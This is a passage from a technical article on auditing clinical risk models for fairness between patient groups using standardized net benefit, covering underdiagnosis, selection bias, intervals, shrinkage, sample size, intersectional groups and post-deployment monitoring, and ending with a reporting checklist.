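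Missed diagnoses also hide some of the model's benefit, because 150 people whom it correctly flagged count as false positives. This lowers the group's apparent sNB, but normally by less than the missed diagnoses raise it. A missed case that the model did not flag raises apparent sNB by one unit divided by the group's size. A missed case that it did flag raises it by a fraction 1 − λ/(1 − t*) of that amount, which is about a third here and is positive whenever λ is below 1 − t*. A group with an unexpectedly high level and an unexpectedly low gain is therefore worth checking for underdiagnosis. Heavy testing that finds harmless disease lowers the apparent level.

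*Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) describes a similar problem in heart failure records. A model that did not account for unequal care estimated lower severity for every non-white group than a model that did. It was also less likely to place visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter. Nobody can observe true severity directly, so the size of the correction depends on the model's assumptions about how care differs.

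The best check is to test a random sample of each group for the disease. If that is too expensive, analysts can calculate how much underdiagnosis it would take to change the ranking. In the UK Biobank diabetes data, if doctors missed no cases among Asian participants, they would have to miss about 31% of cases among Black participants before Black participants had the lowest sNB with nobody treated. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not itself correct for measurement errors that differ between groups.

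### The lowest estimate is usually too low

If several groups have exactly the same true sNB, chance still puts one of them last. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors of equal size:

| Number of groups | How far the lowest estimate falls below the truth, on average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1.13 standard errors |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

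When two groups have the same true benefit, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, standard errors. The average size of a normal error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the average gap between the estimates is 0.80 × 1.41 = 1.13 standard errors. By symmetry, the lower estimate is on average half of this gap below the true benefit.

The bias can be large. With 2,000 people in a group and a 5% prevalence, the standard error of the untreated sNB is about 49 per 10,000. If four such groups have the same true sNB, analysts who compare them will on average report a worst-off group 50 per 10,000 below its true level and a gap of 100 per 10,000.

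Small groups are the most likely to come last by chance. Suppose four groups are truly equal, but three of them each have 25 times as many patients as the fourth. The small group comes last about 43% of the time, compared with 25% if all four were the same size. It comes first just as often, so chance can also hide the fact that a small group is badly off.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found this upward bias in all six measures of inequality between groups that it examined, including the gap. It points out that the bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. An attribute with many small groups, such as language, can appear to produce more inequality than one with a few large groups, even if the true differences are the same.

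### Intervals, shrinkage and sample size

**Bootstrap intervals** show how precise an estimate is. The analyst draws a sample of the same size from each group's patients, with replacement, and recalculates the group's sNB. After repeating this at least a thousand times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works well for a single group with a reasonable number of cases.

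Resampling works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest groups if the analyst picks those groups again in every resample. Each resample adds random error to the error already in the estimates, so for four truly equal groups the average gap rises from 2.06 standard errors in the original estimates to about 2.9 in the resamples. The gap also can't be negative, so an interval that excludes zero is no evidence of a real gap.

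Lum and colleagues correct for this by measuring inequality as the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling error:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

For bootstrap samples, the correction subtracts roughly twice as much. In simulations of 5,000 people in 100 groups, when the groups were truly equal, ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the fully corrected intervals contained it at least 99% of the time. On a standard income dataset, the correction removed apparently significant differences in true positive rates by race and by age. However, a variance doesn't identify which group is worst off.

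To check which group is worst off, analysts can report how often each group comes last across the resamples. They can also choose the worst-off group in one half of the data and estimate its sNB in the other half, which removes the downward bias but makes the estimate less precise. For the gap, the simplest approach is to name the two groups in advance. In UK Biobank, the Asian group's last place is unlikely to be due to chance, because its untreated sNB is nearly six standard errors below the next group's.

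**Shrinkage** moves each estimate towards the overall average, and moves uncertain estimates furthest. If V is the true variance between groups and SE the group's standard error, then

shrunken estimate = average + V/(V + SE²) × (estimate − average)

Suppose the average sNB is 9,600 per 10,000 and the true standard deviation between groups is 50. Shrinkage toward the average moves a small group's estimate from 9,500, with a standard error of 50, to 9,550. It moves a large group's estimate from 9,540, with a standard error of 10, only to 9,542, so the large group becomes the worst off.

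The shrunken estimate is a better guess on average, but it carries an equity risk because if the small group's true value is 9,500, shrinkage moves its estimate towards those of the other groups and help goes to one of them instead. V is also very uncertain with only four or five groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that related Bayesian methods may be more accurate than simple estimates, but favours confidence intervals for statistical and ethical assessment. Analysts who use shrinkage should also publish the original estimates and intervals.

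Sample size is the more basic problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two groups at the 5% significance level, analysts need about 15.7 × π(1 − π)/d² people in each group, where π is the prevalence. At a 5% prevalence, that is about 7,500 people per group for a difference of 100 units per 10,000, and about 30,000 for a difference of 50. Measuring how much a model changes one group's sNB usually takes far fewer people, because the same patients appear in both calculations.

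Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, propose choosing a sample size partly by how much further data would improve the decision. For a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. But the calculation is for net benefit in a whole population, and ranking several groups will often require more data.

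Finding no disparity means little if the sample is too small. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested auditing methods on synthetic patients. They point out that the output can look the same whether there is no disparity or the group is too small to reveal one.

### Which groups to compare

A group's sNB is the weighted mean of the sNBs of its parts, so unless the parts are all equal, at least one has a lower sNB than the whole group. For example, an "Asian" category with an sNB of 9,435 could consist of two equally large communities at 9,300 and 9,570. Splitting groups can therefore lower the true minimum but never raise it, and chance tends to lower the estimated minimum further, so a minimum across four groups is not comparable with one across twenty.

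Combining attributes can also reveal differences that are missed when each attribute is compared separately. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined how often an AI model wrongly reported that a chest X-ray showed nothing abnormal. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and gaps were generally larger between groups defined by a combination of attributes than between groups defined by one.

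Developers can try to correct a model for these combined groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) compared correcting for ethnicity and gender separately with correcting for every combination of the two. The models predicted whether a patient would be admitted, using data from 160,016 visits to an adult emergency department and 22,222 visits to a children's one, both in Boston.

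One method adjusts the predictions until average predicted and observed risks nearly match in every group and risk band. Another trains the model to balance overall accuracy against the highest rate of missed admissions in any group, which is a form of minimax error. These are averages across the combined groups:

| | No correction | Attributes separately | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
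| Calibration error, children | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Missed admissions, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Overall AUC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected model's. The gains for the smallest groups are much less certain. Among American Indian or Alaska Native men, the smallest group in the adult data, correcting for combinations instead of separate attributes reduced missed admissions from 21.8% to 20.6%, but the 95% interval for the second figure was 14.1% to 27.1%. Among non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital, the rate fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, but the interval ran from 0 to 29.3%. The children's data contained only 11 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients of either sex.

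Lett and colleagues report both improvements as statistically significant. But their tests compare 100 random splits of the same visits, so the significance shows that the result is repeatable within these data and is weaker evidence that it would hold for new patients.

The correction also cannot fix a biased label. Doctors admitted white adults on 38.8% of visits and Black adults on 13.7%. Age and severity may explain much of that difference, but if doctors admit too few Black patients, a better-calibrated model will reproduce that error more closely.

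An analyst can also use an algorithm to search for badly served groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) did this for a model that detects an enlarged heart and found groups with recall ranging from 10% to 98%, a wider range than across the usual recorded categories. But in the group with 98% recall, the model correctly cleared only 1.7% of healthy patients, so it was flagging almost everyone. A search also tends to pick out groups for which the model performed badly by chance, so its findings need testing on new patients.

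Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend choosing groups with known health inequalities, including combined groups where relevant, because nobody can examine every combination precisely. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patients on whom clinical models disagree, adds that audits should report statistical power and correct for multiple comparisons. Its clearest result was for a broad group of cardiac patients, and its estimates for smaller cardiac groups were less certain.

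Some groups are not recorded at all. Analysts sometimes estimate each patient's ethnicity instead, but random mistakes mix the groups and make the gap between them look too narrow. If the true sNBs are 9,400 and 9,800, and a fifth of the people assigned to the first group belong to the second, the first group appears to have an sNB of 9,480. If the mistakes are related to illness, the gap can look too narrow or too wide. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers corrections for error rates and applies them to an osteoporosis score. It excludes Asian American and Pacific Islander patients and multiracial patients because accurate prevalence figures were not available, so neither group could have been ranked last.

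### Who gets treated, and what changes later

Assuming full uptake makes groups with low uptake look better off than they are. Suppose two groups have untreated sNBs of 9,500 and 9,520 per 10,000, and a model would add 60 to each if everyone flagged accepted treatment. Under full uptake, the first group appears worse off. If uptake is actually 90% in the first group and 30% in the second, their sNBs with the model are 9,554 and 9,538, so the second group is worse off.

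Doctors' decisions also affect who receives treatment. In the health-cost study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected little of the algorithm's bias, and an audit based only on scores would have come close to the actual proportion of Black patients in the programme. The gap between such an audit and actual treatment could be larger elsewhere, so hospitals should count who receives treatment in each group.

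Once a model is in use, the cases that treatment prevents are missing from the records. In the first worked diabetes example, the model flagged 1,200 of the 10,000 people in group 1, and 300 of them would have developed diabetes. If the programme prevents 58% of those cases, only 126 appear in the records. An analyst who applies the sNB formula to the new records counts 1,074 false positives and concludes that the model reduces the group's benefit by 37 units per 10,000, when it actually adds 82. The error is greatest where treatment prevents the most illness, so the group that benefits most can appear to benefit least. Dividing the 126 cases by 1 − 0.58 recovers the original 300, provided the programme works as well locally as it did in the trial. Introducing the model at some clinics before others gives a more reliable comparison.

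A model's performance can also deteriorate faster for some groups than for others. Matos and colleagues describe a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery, which researchers built from American veterans' records for 2013 and followed for ten years. Accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients, and the gap grew. Groups that benefit least at the start may be the first to lose that benefit, so a single audit before launch is not enough.

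Automatic monitoring may help, but its alarms need local testing. Roy and colleagues tried a method that adds up deviations from past performance and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On their synthetic data, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the random set of patients than on the disease, so a limit that works at one hospital may fail at another.

### A reporting checklist

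TRIPOD+AI is the 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues count 11 of its 27 items that urge developers to consider underserved populations, but Matos and colleagues say that it gives few specifics on fairness. Their 2026 review calls for measures of clinical benefit, confidence intervals and attention to combined groups. An audit that follows both should report:

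1. The groups, the reasons for choosing them, and any groups left out for lack of data.
2. The outcome label, any evidence that doctors miss the outcome more often in some groups, and the t* and λ for each group.
3. The number of patients and cases in each group.
4. Each group's sNB before and after the model, with 95% intervals for both levels and for the change.
5. The worst-off group before and after, and how often it came last across the resamples.
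6. The gap before and after, with an interval and the names of the two groups.
7. The uptake in each group and the date of the next audit.
8. Whether any group lost benefit, and which groups have an interval that leaves a loss possible.
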